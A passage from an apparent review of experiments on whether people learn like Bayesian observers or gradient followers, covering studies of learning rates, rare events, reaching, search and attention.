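| 5 | 10 | 1% | 0.11 |
| 5 | 30 | over 99.9% | 1.00 |
| 25 | 30 | 2% | 0.12 |
| 25 | 100 | 92% | 0.93 |

After an error of 30, a learner should abandon the old estimate if noise is low but barely adjust it if noise is high. After a jump, only one outcome is still relevant, so the best learning rate stays high for a few trials, at about 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4. A gradient learner with a fixed step would use the same rate throughout.

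### How closely people follow the pattern

A 2010 study by Matthew Nassar, Robert Wilson, Benjamin Heasly and Joshua Gold introduced a task that made it possible to observe these rates directly. Nassar (2012) reprints the study as a chapter of his doctoral thesis, *A Computational Role for Arousal in Optimal Inference*. In the main task, 28 people predicted the next number in a series between 0 and 300. The average of the series jumped without warning about once every 25 trials. The noise had a standard deviation of 5, 15, 25 or 35, fixed within each block of 200 trials. Participants knew that the numbers were noisy and that the process would change, and they earned $8 to $15 depending on their accuracy.

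Their learning rates followed the main features of the Bayesian pattern. The rates rose after errors that were large for the current level of noise, then fell gradually as participants saw more outcomes from the new average. In a second task, participants also marked a range that they were 85 per cent confident would contain the next number. They became less certain after a jump, and the outcomes that followed influenced them more.

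However, people differed greatly, with some moving most of the way to each new number and others largely ignoring it. Nassar and his co-authors reproduced these differences with the approximately Bayesian model by letting each person expect jumps at a different rate. If this explanation is right, a person who moves most of the way to every number is updating correctly from a mistaken belief that jumps are frequent. The data fit this explanation, but they would probably look much the same if the person simply overreacted to everything.

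The design also let participants move their prediction only to a point between the old one and the latest number, so every learning rate had to lie between 0 and 1. This ruled out overshooting and moving in the wrong direction, errors that some participants made in the bag experiments.

### Taking noise for change

In most earlier studies, participants could easily recognise noise because the experimenters displayed its level on the screen or made the jumps too large to mistake for noise. In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, Pulcu and Browning (2025) removed these clues. They asked 70 members of the public to choose repeatedly between two shapes, in six blocks of 60 trials. Each shape brought both a win and a loss. The two shapes' wins added up to £1, as did their losses, so participants only had to track the win and the loss for one shape.

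In volatile blocks, the average jumped every 9 to 15 trials between a low range (25 to 40 pence) and a high one (60 to 75 pence). In stable blocks, it stayed constant. The noise had a standard deviation of either 5 or 35 pence. Outcomes spread about as widely in a stable, high-noise block as in a volatile, low-noise one, so only the order of outcomes distinguished the two. Participants knew that the best option might change but not that the blocks differed in noise and volatility. They picked the better option on 71 per cent of trials.

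Volatility raised people's learning rates, as it should. Noise should have lowered them, as it did for an ideal observer that faced the same outcomes, but it had no consistent effect on people. More noise made people learn faster in stable blocks and slightly slower in volatile blocks, though the slowing was too small to distinguish from chance.

To find the cause, Pulcu and Browning damaged the ideal observer in several ways and looked for the version that behaved most like people. When the model couldn't track changes in noise, it treated every surprise as volatility and its learning rate rose steeply in noisy blocks. When it couldn't track volatility, its learning rate fell in volatile blocks, and people showed neither pattern. Blurring the model's estimates produced the best match. The intact model weighs many possible levels of noise and volatility, and the researchers reduced the number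 of levels, in the extreme case to just "high" and "low", until the model's choices resembled those of a given participant. Matching people took more blurring for noise than for volatility, and the blurred model tended to misclassify noisy trials as volatile. When the researchers sorted the trials by the blurred model's estimates, people's learning rates rose with estimated volatility and fell with estimated noise. They concluded that people perceive noise poorly but respond sensibly to the noise they perceive.

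The researchers acknowledge that the argument is partly circular, because they fitted the amount of blurring to the same choices they had used to calculate the learning rates. They therefore also examined the pupil size of 36 participants, since pupils tend to widen when people revise their beliefs. Pupils widened when the blurred model estimated high volatility or low noise, but pupil size did not follow the blocks' actual volatility and noise in this way. The blurred model's noise estimate also explained some variation in pupil size that the intact model did not, though the evidence was modest (p = 0.04). Its volatility estimate explained no additional variation.

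The reviewers for *eLife*, which published the study, wanted a wider range of models. One suggested that people might mistake noise for a switch to a different hidden state. The other asked for a formal comparison that would penalise the blurred model for its flexibility. In response, Pulcu and Browning tested a hidden-state model and a simple prediction-error model, and neither reproduced the human pattern. They accept that other hidden-state models might. Both reviewers were satisfied with the revision.

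Foucault, Weber and Hunt offer a different explanation in *Environmental dynamics shape human learning*. Noise makes each outcome less informative, so people should learn more slowly from it. But noise also produces larger errors, and someone watching for jumps has reason to learn faster after a large error. Even a good Bayesian learner might therefore learn faster in noisy conditions. Participants in their own experiments had instructions about how the outcomes would change, and could distinguish a change in the average from a change in the noise. Pulcu and Browning's participants had no such instructions and may have been watching for jumps. The averages in that task did jump, but the ideal observer treated change as a drift of varying speed. Some of the apparent error may therefore come from comparing people with a standard that assumes the wrong kind of change.

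### Learning when unsure what one saw

In the experiments so far, the outcome was clear and only its cause was uncertain. Ganesh, Cichy and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Integration of Perceptual and Reward Information in an Uncertain World*, studied people who were unsure what they had chosen. In each trial, 98 participants picked one of two striped patches that differed in contrast. The patch with the stronger contrast was the better choice in some blocks, and the weaker one in others. The better choice paid off 70 or 90 per cent of the time. Participants had to learn this anew in each of twelve blocks, and after each outcome they reported the probability of reward on a slider.

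When the patches look alike, a person who wins can't be sure which kind of patch paid off. Suppose the stronger patch pays off either 90 or 10 per cent of the time. For someone certain of having chosen the stronger patch, a win has a likelihood ratio of 9. For someone only 60 per cent sure, the probability of a win is 58 per cent if the stronger patch's rate is 90 per cent and 42 per cent if it is 10 per cent, a ratio of 1.4. For someone 50 per cent sure, the ratio is 1, so the person should learn nothing from the win.

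People learned less from outcomes when the patches were hard to tell apart. Ganesh and colleagues split each person's learning rate into a part that grew with the difference in contrast between the patches and a part that stayed the same regardless of that difference. The coefficient of the first part averaged 0.08 and that of the second averaged 0.12. For a simulated ideal learner, the second coefficient was close to zero. People therefore also had a fixed tendency to follow prediction errors, which the researchers interpret as a shortcut that simplifies learning.

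The shortcut seems to reduce accuracy, since people with a larger fixed part gave less accurate estimates of the reward probability. People who discounted unclear outcomes more were no more accurate in the main analysis, but they were more accurate in an analysis that considered the size of each revision and not its direction. The editors of *eLife* called the evidence solid but wanted the researchers to consider additional models.

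Participants also underestimated the probabilities. With easily distinguishable patches and a true probability of 70 per cent, the average report was 66. With similar patches it was 63, and when the true probability was 90 per cent it was 82. A simulated learner that ignored its uncertainty about the patches also underestimated the probabilities, because it credited some wins to the wrong kind of patch. But the human averages include the first trials of each block, when no one could yet know the answer, so even a perfect learner's average would have been somewhat too low.

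### Description and experience

People seem to reason better in these tasks than in the cab and engineer problems. Schulze and Hertwig (2021), in *A description–experience gap in statistical intuitions*, attribute much of this difference to how people receive the information. A 1967 review of more than 160 experiments concluded that probability theory gave a good first description of human inference, but within a few years Kahneman and Tversky were arguing that people were not Bayesian at all. By then the methods had changed. Earlier researchers usually let participants watch the evidence arrive piece by piece, while later ones mostly described a situation in writing and asked for one answer. Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article listed over a dozen biases, and all but two of the tasks behind them relied on description alone.

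Better evidence comes from studies that changed the format but kept the problem the same. In a meta-analysis covering 20 years, describing a problem with counts of cases instead of conditional probabilities raised the share of correct answers by about 20 percentage points. Letting people watch simulated outcomes improved their answers to several classic problems. People also interpreted a medical test more accurately after seeing a series of representative patients than after reading the probabilities. In an experiment by Schulze and Hertwig, children who experienced the evidence did better than adults who read about it.

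Schulze and Hertwig suggest several reasons. Experience can make the calculation easier, because people can keep a running average without multiplying probabilities or remembering individual outcomes. It also lets people correct themselves in small steps, even when they couldn't explain what they are doing. But experience helps only if it is representative. People tend to neglect how the sample they have seen came about, so a biased sample misleads them.

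Experience doesn't make people fully Bayesian either. In the bag experiments that asked for a new answer after every draw, participants saw the evidence arrive but still gave it only about half its proper weight. People probably look more Bayesian in studies of learning rates partly because the test is easier to pass. A bag problem has one correct answer, whereas most learning-rate studies check whether the rate rises and falls where it should, and some let the model expect a different amount of change for each person.

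### Rare events

People who learn from experience can also make choices that seem to contradict their own probability estimates. In a 2009 experiment, Greg Barron and Eldad Yechiam had participants choose repeatedly between a sure loss of 3 points and a gamble with a 15 per cent chance of losing 20 points and otherwise no loss. Both options lose 3 points on average. Participants preferred the gamble, as though they gave the rare loss too little weight, yet they estimated its probability at around 25 per cent. At that probability the gamble would lose 5 points on average, so they should have avoided it.

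Szollosi, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*, found the same paradox in three experiments with 412 participants. Participants made 120 choices or, in some groups, only watched the outcomes. From the 41st trial on, they also estimated the chance that the rare outcome would come next. In the two larger experiments, the researchers examined how each person's estimates varied with the time since the last rare outcome.

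The estimates of 23 per cent of these participants showed no such variation, which is correct for a sequence without any pattern. The others appeared to look for a pattern. Their estimates were typically low for about five trials after a rare outcome and then rose, as if another one were becoming due. Of all participants, 83 per cent chose the gamble less often when their estimates were higher.

Szollosi and colleagues explain both halves of the paradox by this search for patterns. People who try to predict each outcome give widely varying estimates, and since a scale from 0 to 100 has far more room above 15 than below it, the variation raises the average. The same people predict the common outcome on most trials, and whenever they do, the gamble looks better than the sure loss. Faulty memory does not explain the overestimates, because participants in the three payment conditions, when asked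 at the end how many rare outcomes they had seen, gave averages between 14.6 and 15.5, below the true number of 18.

The explanation accounts for the choices only if people act on a yes-or-no prediction of whether the rare loss will come next. Someone who believes it has a 25 per cent chance of coming next should still take the sure loss on that trial. Paying people for accurate estimates as well as good choices brought their estimates closer to 15 per cent, though people who only made estimates came closest. But people paid for both also chose the gamble more often.

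Like the participants who mistook noise for volatility, most people in these experiments treated a stable process as a changing one. Szollosi and colleagues consider this a reasonable default because few real environments stay stable. On that view, people may be reasoning soundly from a wrong assumption.

### Different rules, same learning rate

The rare-event results also show a limit of the learning rate as a measure. Under the prediction-error formula, a person with any positive learning rate expects an outcome more after seeing it, but most of Szollosi and colleagues' participants expected the rare outcome less after seeing it. A researcher could still fit a learning rate to their choices, but it would describe a process the participants were not using.

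Choice experiments are especially prone to this problem, because researchers can estimate a learning rate from choices only by fitting a model. *Widely used bandit tasks elicit diverging belief updating phenotypes in healthy adults* points out that the common models fix in advance how learning may vary. For example, many allow the rate only to rise with uncertainty or surprise, so they cannot represent a person whose rate falls.

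The learning rate can be calculated directly from each revision, without a fitted model, but it is still ambiguous. One reviewer of Foucault and colleagues noted that when errors were smallest and the average moved in jumps, participants changed their prediction on only about a fifth of trials. Suppose a person ignores four out of five small errors and otherwise always uses a learning rate of 0.5. Their average rate will be 0.1 for small errors and 0.5 for large ones, which looks like Bayesian adaptation to jumps. The reviewer asked for a comparison with a fixed-rate learner of this kind, and the researchers agreed to add one.

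Wilson, Nassar and Gold (2013), in *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems*, showed that a learner can also come close to the Bayesian solution by running a few simple prediction-error rules, each with its own fixed learning rate, and shifting weight between them. Such a mixture also matched people's behaviour in a prediction task. Wilson, Nassar and colleagues (2018), in a *Correction* to that paper, reported a mistake that changed some of the results. The mathematical result does not depend on the human data, so an observer who sees only the predictions may still be unable to tell a Bayesian learner from one who combines a few fixed-rate rules.

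## Experiments on movement and search: do people follow gradients?

Movements and searches show which options a person tried as well as what the person expects, which makes it easier than with predictions alone to judge whether people follow gradients.

The claim that people follow gradients can mean two things. People might correct an estimate along the gradient of their error, for example by aiming somewhat further left after a throw lands to the right of the target. To do this, they need to see the size and direction of the error. Or they might climb the gradient of reward. When they learn only how much reward an action brought, they can try slightly different actions and move towards the ones that bring more. Both ideas differ from gradients of image brightness, which matter in the perception paper that Tian and colleagues cite for this departure.

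Unlike a Bayesian learner, someone who only follows the error gradient makes the same correction after the same error, however uncertain they were beforehand. Someone who only climbs the reward gradient stops at the first peak, even if a higher one lies beyond a dip, and never tries a distant option just because it is unfamiliar. A full Bayesian learner has beliefs about every option, including untried ones, and will cross the dip if the chance of finding something better is worth the lower rewards along the way.

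### Correcting errors that do not matter

In many movement experiments, participants reach for a target without seeing their hand, while a cursor shows where the hand supposedly is. Cheng and Sabes (2007), in *Calibration of visually guided reaching is driven by error-corrective learning*, shifted the cursor by a random amount on each reach. Participants did not notice the shifts, yet they corrected for at least a fifth of each error on the next reach, and the corrections then gradually faded. A gradient learner with a fixed learning rate would make the same kind of correction but keep it, whereas a Bayesian learner who expects disturbances to be temporary would let it fade.

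If people follow the error gradient automatically, they should correct even errors that make no difference to the task. In 2012 Schaefer, Shelly and Thoroughman reported in *Beside the Point* that people do adapt their reaches to such errors, even without correcting them during the movement. People adapted more when the error also affected success.

Telling people to ignore an error has a similarly limited effect. In one experiment in *Task Instructions and the Need for Feedback Correction*, a force pushed 24 participants' hands off course while the experimenters varied how large the error looked on the screen. Participants had to bring the cursor back to the target in one task and let the force push their hand away in the other. The instruction changed how they used vision during the movement, but not how much vision contributed to their adaptation.

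In a more recent study, *Implicit motor adaptation patterns in a redundant motor task*, participants held a virtual stick with both hands and reached for targets with its tip. For 20 of them, the researchers tilted the displayed stick around its tip by up to 6 degrees, too little for anyone to notice. The tilt did not move the tip, so these participants had nothing to correct. They still adapted their movements, which pulled the tip off course.

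Most of these results are compatible with Bayes' rule, even though they look like blind error correction. A person who is learning how a cursor responds to the hand should learn from every informative error, whether or not it affects performance on the current task. The stick experiment is harder to explain this way, because the adaptation made performance worse.

*The influence of task outcome on implicit motor learning* describes an experiment in which the cursor always missed the target's centre by the same angle, whatever the participant did. Unconscious adaptation was markedly weaker when the target was large enough for the cursor to hit it anyway. The error was the same size and just as informative about the cursor, so neither the error gradient nor Bayes' rule gives an obvious reason to learn less from it.

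All these experiments varied the error or its importance but not the person's certainty, so they do not test the prediction that most clearly distinguishes a gradient learner from a Bayesian one.

### Climbing towards reward

In *The gradient of the reinforcement landscape influences sensorimotor learning*, Cashaback, Lao and colleagues (2019) removed the error signal. Participants held the handle of a robotic arm, with a mirror hiding their hand, and tried to reach through a small target 20 cm away. After a hit, the target expanded, a pleasant noise sounded and they earned some money. After a miss, nothing happened. Participants did not know that a computer awarded hits with a probability that depended on the angle of the reach.

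In the first experiment, with 80 people, a reach in the person's usual direction had a one-third chance of reward. The chance rose the further a reach turned to one side, and the researchers scaled the slope to the natural scatter of each person's reaches. For half of the participants it rose by 22 percentage points per standard deviation of that scatter, up to 100 per cent, and for the others by 11 points, up to 67 per cent.

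Among those who learned at all, the people on the steep slope learned faster over 350 reaches than those on the shallow slope (p = 0.012, one-tailed). More people also learned on the steep slope, where 37 of 40 clearly shifted their aim, compared with 29 of 40 on the shallow slope.

A steeper slope should speed up a Bayesian learner too, because it makes each outcome stronger evidence. Suppose a learner is unsure whether the chance of reward rises to the right or to the left, and a reach one standard deviation to the right earns a reward. On the steep slope, the probability of that reward is 5/9 if the chance rises to the right and 1/9 if it rises to the left, a likelihood ratio of 5. On the shallow slope, the probabilities are 4/9 and 2/9, a ratio of 2. The first experiment therefore shows that steepness affects learning, but not that people follow the gradient.

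In the second experiment, another 40 people started in a valley, with a steep slope on one side leading to certain reward and a shallow slope on the other leading to a 67 per cent chance of reward. Of these, 26 climbed the steep slope, 9 ended up on the lower peak and 5 stayed near the middle. Early luck played a part, as people whose first success came on the steep slope usually went on to climb it. A first success on the shallow slope was a poor predictor of where people would finish.

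Cashaback and colleagues explain both experiments with a model that remembers only where it is currently aiming. After a rewarded reach, the aim moves 40 per cent of the way to where the hand went. After a miss, the aim stays put and the next reach scatters more widely. The model never calculates a slope. It climbs because rewarded reaches lie uphill more often than downhill, and as long as the slope is constant, its average movement follows from the model's equations:

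average change in aim per reach = 0.40 × steepness × variance of the reach

If distances are measured in standard deviations of the person's usual scatter, the variance after a miss is about 1.47. The aim then moves uphill by an average of about 0.13 on the steep slope and half as much on the shallow one. The formula also shows that scatter is useful, because a perfectly consistent reacher would never find out which direction is uphill.

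The researchers fitted the model only to the first experiment, and it predicted roughly how many people would climb each side in the second. It was less accurate for the five who stayed near the middle. The researchers base their case for the model on this good fit and on its simplicity. They did not directly compare it with a Bayesian learner.

The nine people on the lower peak did what a hill-climber would do, but a Bayesian learner might have ended up there too. Participants were told only to hit the target, so they had little reason to suspect that there were two peaks. They probably did not notice that their aim had shifted, since the average change was only about 7 degrees. Someone who assumes that there is one best direction, and now succeeds on two reaches out of three, has little reason to go back through the valley.

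Cashaback and colleagues expect their model to work only over small distances, where the natural scatter in people's movements is wide enough for them to detect a slope. Over larger distances, people would probably have to explore deliberately.

### Looking for the highest point

To study deliberate exploration directly, Borji and Itti, in *Bayesian optimization explains human active search* (2013), asked 23 students, none of them majoring in mathematics or engineering, to find the highest point of each of 25 hidden curves. Clicking on the horizontal axis revealed the curve's height at that point. Students gained points for finding the peak to within a narrow margin and lost one point for every click. They found the peak in 74 per cent of trials and used 12.8 clicks on average.

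Borji and Itti gave the same problems to 24 optimisation algorithms. The students beat all of them when accuracy and number of clicks counted equally. Gradient descent and related methods did not reach half the students' accuracy within twice as many clicks. Some other methods, including local searches restarted from many points, could match the students' accuracy but needed far more evaluations of the curve, in some cases up to a thousand times as many.

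The researchers compared where people and the remaining algorithms clicked and how far they moved between clicks. Overall, the algorithms most like people used Bayesian optimisation. Such an algorithm estimates the curve's height at every point and the uncertainty of each estimate, and uses both to choose where to look next.

The gradient methods were left out of this comparison because they had performed poorly. The result therefore rules out that people simply climb from one starting point, but not that they use slopes as part of a better strategy. Borji and Itti noticed that students clicked more often in spiky regions, near local peaks, and concluded that they sometimes followed the local gradient. This is weak evidence, because a Bayesian searcher would also click around a promising peak. In pilot trials, people seemed to do even better when told the slope of the curve and how it was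 changing, which suggests that they can use gradient information when they have it.

A follow-up experiment tested more directly whether people rely on the local slope. Sixteen students saw three points on a hidden curve and guessed its height further to the right. If they had extended the most recent slope, their guesses would have fallen on a straight line through the last two points. A Bayesian curve-fitting model predicted their guesses much better than the line did, for all three types of curve.

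The comparison with algorithms also has weaknesses. One reviewer for NIPS, the conference that published the paper, wanted fewer and more thoughtful measures of how well each model fitted, and a more careful check of whether participants resembled one another. Individual differences did matter in a later study by Sandholtz (2021), which found many people whose searches fitted none of the Bayesian selection rules initially considered, and extended the rules to describe them better. "Bayesian optimisation" also covers many possible strategies, so it is easier for one of them to fit than for a single gradient rule.

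### Searching a grid

*Generalization guides human exploration in vast decision spaces* (Wu, Schulz and colleagues, 2018) compared 27 models person by person. In three experiments, participants clicked on tiles to reveal rewards, and neighbouring tiles tended to have similar rewards. The first experiment used a single row of tiles, the second used an 11-by-11 grid with computer-generated rewards, and the third used grids of the same size with rewards based on real crop yields. In the second experiment, each of the 80 participants searched eight grids, with 20 or 40 clicks per grid. Half had to earn as much as possible, and the other half had to find the largest reward.

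The most successful model forms a belief about every tile by generalising from the tiles already revealed. It then gives each tile a score:

score = expected reward + bonus × uncertainty

The bonus that best described a typical person was about 0.5 times the standard deviation. For example, an unfamiliar tile with an expected reward of 50 and a standard deviation of 20 would score 60, higher than a familiar tile known to be worth 55. A pure hill-climber would have no reason to prefer the unfamiliar tile.

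The table shows how well five of the models predicted people's choices. A score of 0 means no better than random guessing, and 1 means perfect prediction. The number in brackets is how many people the model described better than the other 26 models did.

| Model | Row of tiles (81 people) | Generated grid (80 people) | Crop-yield grid (80 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian generalisation with uncertainty bonus | 0.29 (48) | 0.24 (4) | 0.14 (2) |
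| The same, with a preference for nearby tiles | 0.23 (10) | 0.38 (60) | 0.33 (47) |
| Separate Bayesian estimate for each tile, with bonus and preference for nearby tiles | 0.21 (1) | 0.36 (12) | 0.33 (21) |
| Staying near the last click | 0.12 (0) | 0.28 (0) | 0.25 (2) |
| Staying near after a new best reward, otherwise trying another tile, preferably nearby | 0.05 (0) | 0.26 (0) | 0.21 (1) |

Bayesian generalisation was clearly the best model for the largest number of people, but it was often only slightly more accurate than the alternatives. On both grids, a model that stayed near the last click predicted choices better than Bayesian generalisation without a preference for nearby tiles. People evidently search locally, though this may be partly because moving the mouse takes effort.

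Local search can't be the whole explanation, because it earns too little reward. In *Mapping the unknown*, an earlier report on the generated grids, Wu, Schulz and colleagues (2017) simulated a searcher whose only rule was to stay near its last click. It earned almost the same average reward as random clicking, and the best tile it found was worse. A simulated Bayesian searcher with the uncertainty bonus earned about as much as people did.

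The local searcher in these simulations doesn't use rewards, so it doesn't follow gradients. The simple rule closest to gradient following is the last one in the table, which stays nearby after finding a new best reward. None of the 27 models uses revealed neighbours to estimate which way rewards are rising and then steps in that direction. The study provides good evidence that people generalise and seek out uncertain options, but it didn't test the most natural form of hill-climbing.

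Later studies supported the uncertainty bonus. *Developmental changes in exploration resemble stochastic optimization* compared searchers of different ages and found that removing generalisation, the bonus or randomness in choice from the model made it describe behaviour less well. *Dopamine depletion in Parkinson’s increases directed but not random exploration* used the same kind of model on an 8-by-8 grid and found that the disease affected the search for uncertain options but not the randomness of choices. This suggests that the bonus captures more than erratic clicking.

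However, people underestimated the correlation between neighbouring tiles. The true correlation in the generated grids was 0.61 in rough environments and 0.88 in smooth ones, but the fitted value for the typical participant corresponds to about 0.42 and hardly differed between the two. People thus barely adjusted for the difference in smoothness, much as participants in the bag experiments barely adjusted for the composition of the bags. But Wu and colleagues found in simulations that assuming too little correlation can improve results, especially during the first few clicks, so this error may have done participants little harm.

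### Changing one causal link at a time

A searcher can also move through a set of theories in small steps. Bramley, Dayan and colleagues (2016), in *Formalizing Neurath's Ship*, studied how people work out which parts of a system cause changes in which others. The title refers to the philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared revising our knowledge to rebuilding a ship at sea, where sailors can replace planks but never start again from the keel.

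A full Bayesian learner would have to track the probability of every possible causal theory. With three variables, each of the three pairs can have no link or a link in either direction, which makes 27 combinations. Excluding the two in which causes run in a circle leaves 25 possible theories. Four variables allow 543, and five allow 29,281.

Bramley and colleagues propose that people hold a single theory and revise it one link at a time, reconsidering each link in light of recent evidence while leaving the others unchanged. Three experiments supported this account. Like the learner in Cashaback and colleagues' reaching model, such a learner remembers only its current position. It can also get stuck in a similar way. If a better theory differs in two links, and changing either one alone makes the fit worse, the learner will tend to keep its current theory.

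The experiments support the broader claim that people move from one best guess to a neighbouring one instead of weighing all the alternatives. They don't show gradient learning in the strict sense, because a causal link is either there or not, so there is no slope to follow.

### Learning how much each click counts

The experiment with the most explicit model of gradient learning uses sound. *Humans Learn to Weight Evidence Unevenly Over Time* (Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues, annual conference of the Cognitive Science Society, 2025) analysed data from 186 people. In each trial, participants heard 20 clicks within one second, some in the left ear and some in the right. They said which ear had received more clicks and then learned whether they were correct.

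Only the totals matter, so every click should have the same weight. People weighted the clicks fairly evenly at first, but over hundreds of trials their weights formed a bump in which the later clicks counted for less. Meanwhile, people made fewer errors and responded faster. Xiong and colleagues attribute the improvement to people settling on a stable but biased strategy after a noisy start.

Their basic model gives each of the 20 positions its own weight and adjusts it after feedback, following the gradient of the error. Apart from a slow decay of all the weights, the adjustment for one click is

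change in weight = ± learning rate × (1 − probability given to the correct answer)

The sign is positive for clicks on the correct side and negative for the others. The weights change more after hard trials than after easy ones. If the model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.55, they change 4.5 times as much as they would if the probability had been 0.90.

This model predicted people's choices better than three standard models did, and a more flexible version, which uses a small neural network to produce the weights, predicted them best. In the standard models, people keep the same strategy throughout, so this result shows that people learn from feedback, but not that they follow a gradient. Xiong and colleagues did not include a Bayesian learner that revises its beliefs about how much each click should count.

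The gradient does not by itself explain the uneven weights either, because clicks in all 20 positions are equally likely to point to the correct side, and following the gradient should, on average, treat them alike. Xiong and colleagues describe the ideal adjustments as uniform. To explain the bump, they add two constraints: later clicks provide less new information about the underlying odds, and a gate in the brain opens gradually after a trial begins, suppressing the earliest clicks. With suitable settings, these constraints produce a curve of roughly the right shape, but the experiment did not measure either of them. If the explanation is correct, the departure from equal weighting comes from limits on hearing and attention, and gradient learning determines only how that departure develops.

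### Gradient steps as approximate Bayesian inference

Even good evidence that people take gradient steps would not necessarily count against Bayes' rule, because the Kalman filter also takes steps along the error gradient, with a size that depends on uncertainty. So does the model in the grid experiments that estimates each tile separately.

Small random steps can approximate Bayes' rule too. An earlier model derived from Markov chain Monte Carlo inspired the reaching model of Cashaback and colleagues. Markov chain Monte Carlo is a family of methods that explore a probability distribution by moving between nearby points, and statisticians use it when a posterior is too complicated to calculate. Bramley and colleagues based their one-link-at-a-time learner on similar techniques. Xiong and colleagues suggest that their gradient steps may amount to approximate inference about which strategy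 to use.

The test that separates a plain gradient learner from a Bayesian one is to change the learner's uncertainty while keeping the error the same, as with the animals in conditioning experiments. Ganesh and colleagues came close to this in their striped-patch experiment by varying how sure people were of what they had chosen. The participants' learning rates had a part that depended on uncertainty and a fixed part like a gradient learner's.

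For reward, the equivalent test would keep the local slope and the latest payoffs the same while changing what people know about distant options. A hill-climber would ignore the change, but the uncertainty bonus in the grid experiments suggests that people would respond to it, at least when they can see all the options. In the reaching experiment, people could not see that there were other options, and the case for hill-climbing is much stronger there.

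Distinguishing a hill-climber from someone who approximates Bayes' rule by taking random steps to sample from the posterior would require longer experiments. A hill-climber that reaches the lower of two peaks stays there, whereas the sampler occasionally leaves and, given long enough, spends most of its time where the posterior probability is highest. Cashaback and colleagues' participants made only 350 rewarded or unrewarded reaches, too few to show whether the nine on the lower peak would eventually have left it.

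## Experiments with more information than people can take in

In the grid experiments each click revealed a single number, and in the reaching experiment each movement earned either a reward or nothing. Everyday situations usually contain more information, and people may learn poorly from them because they take in only part of what they see. To show that overload is the cause, researchers have to show that people didn't use useful information and that they didn't use it because there was too much to take in.

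### Steering through a tunnel

Tian and colleagues' source for overload is a doctoral thesis in aerospace engineering, Mulder (1999), *Cybernetics of tunnel-in-the-sky displays*. A tunnel-in-the-sky display draws the planned route as a row of square frames, with long lines joining their corners. A pilot who keeps the aircraft in the middle of this tunnel is on course. Engineers developed the display to spare pilots the work of mentally combining attitude, height and position, which conventional instruments show separately. In six experiments, pilots steered a simulated aircraft while Mulder varied what the display showed.

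One experiment compared the long lines with the frames. When the aircraft drifts off course, the angles of the lines on the screen change and the frames shift relative to one another, so a pilot can see the error from either cue. Four participants flew with only the lines, only the frames, or both. With both, they generally stayed closest to the route and found the task easiest. Neither cue consistently dominated, and each seemed to make up for the other's weaknesses. If the participants had been overloaded, adding a second set of cues should have made their flying worse.

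Their errors did generally grow when they had to control height and sideways position at the same time. Estimates from a model fitted to their steering also showed longer reaction delays, which Mulder attributes to divided attention. But this condition gave them a second task as well as more to look at.

In one experiment, pilots saw only one small part of the tunnel, at a fixed distance of 100, 200, 400 or 800 metres ahead. At 100 metres they followed the route more accurately than they had with the whole tunnel in an earlier experiment, but they rated the task as harder and controlled the aircraft less steadily. The geometry of the display explains these results better than overload does, although no other result looks as much like overload. When the aircraft is slightly off course, the nearest part of the tunnel moves a long way across the screen, whereas a distant part hardly moves. A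 pilot who can see only the nearest part therefore notices small errors and keeps correcting them.

The clearest case of unused information comes from pilots flying in a crosswind, when an aircraft does not travel exactly where its nose points. In principle, pilots can work out the direction of travel from the way the tunnel marking their route moves on the screen. Mulder tested whether four professional pilots did so in *Flight-path Vector Symbology in Tunnel-in-the-sky Displays*. They did not use the movement well enough to steer by it and relied on the direction of the nose instead. When a symbol on the screen showed the direction of travel, they used it, followed the route more accurately and reported less effort.

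The remedy was thus to show the pilots more. Mulder concludes that the tunnel's movement was too faint a cue, not that the screen showed too much. The symbol was less useful in rapidly changing turbulence, when it jumped about and the pilots apparently insisted on chasing it. They mentioned a higher visual workload in these conditions, yet rated the task as a whole as easier.

Mulder also tried to estimate how pilots divided their attention, using a model that treats a pilot as an optimal controller with noisy perception. In the first experiment, his estimate from the model was that pilots gave almost all their attention to how far the aircraft was tilting and hardly any to its distance from the route. But he found that two assumptions about the pilots' priorities led to different estimates and fitted the data about equally well. After a second disappointing attempt, he abandoned the model.

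The thesis therefore supports the claim that people can leave useful information unused, but not that overload is the reason. None of the six experiments was designed to test overload. They also measured how practised pilots steer, not how people's beliefs change. In the experiment with the symbol, each pilot completed 72 practice runs before measurements began.

### Learning which feature predicts reward

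To test selective learning, researchers need a task in which they know exactly which information is useful. Niv, Daniel and colleagues (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning in Multidimensional Environments Relies on Attention Mechanisms*, had people choose repeatedly among three objects that differed in colour, shape and pattern. Only one of these dimensions mattered at a time, and within it only one feature, such as red. Choosing an object with that feature earned a reward 75 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for any other object.

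An ideal observer would consider all nine features, starting with a probability of 1/9 for each. Suppose a participant chooses a red square with dots and wins. A win is three times as likely if the winning feature is red, square or dotted as it is if it's one of the other six. The probability therefore rises to 1/5 for each of the chosen object's three features and falls to 1/15 for each of the others.

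People who ignore part of an observation can overreact to the rest. Someone who thinks only about colour starts with a probability of 1/3 for red and raises it to 3/5 after a win. This person has used a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of red, but the correct ratio is 2, because the shape or the pattern could also have been responsible for the win. They have also learned nothing about squares or dots.

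Models of attention-weighted learning describe less extreme versions of the same behaviour. Each feature has a learned value, and each dimension has an attention weight:

value of an object = sum over dimensions of (attention × value of the object's feature)

new value of a feature = old value + learning rate × attention to its dimension × prediction error

Suppose all values start at zero, the learning rate is 0.3 and the reward is 1. If a person who sees all three features divides attention evenly among them, red, square and dotted each gain 0.10. If 80 per cent of attention goes to colour and 10 per cent to each of the others, red gains 0.24, eight times the 0.03 that square and dotted each gain.

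In Niv and colleagues' study, the model that best predicted participants' choices produced this focus indirectly. It let a feature's value fade whenever the chosen object lacked that feature, so only features that a person kept choosing retained much value. It predicted choices better than an ideal Bayesian learner did. Brain scans suggested that regions involved in controlling attention help select the relevant dimensions.

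In the equations above, attention affects both which object a person chooses and how much the person learns from the outcome. These effects can occur separately, since someone might choose by colour alone and still learn about shape from the result. *Abstract rule learning promotes cognitive flexibility in complex environments across species* therefore compares models of rats' behaviour in which attention influences choice, learning or both. There is evidence that attention influences learning in people. When researchers recorded which dimensions people viewed, models that restricted learning to those dimensions fitted better. People also favoured dimensions containing a feature that had already acquired a high value.

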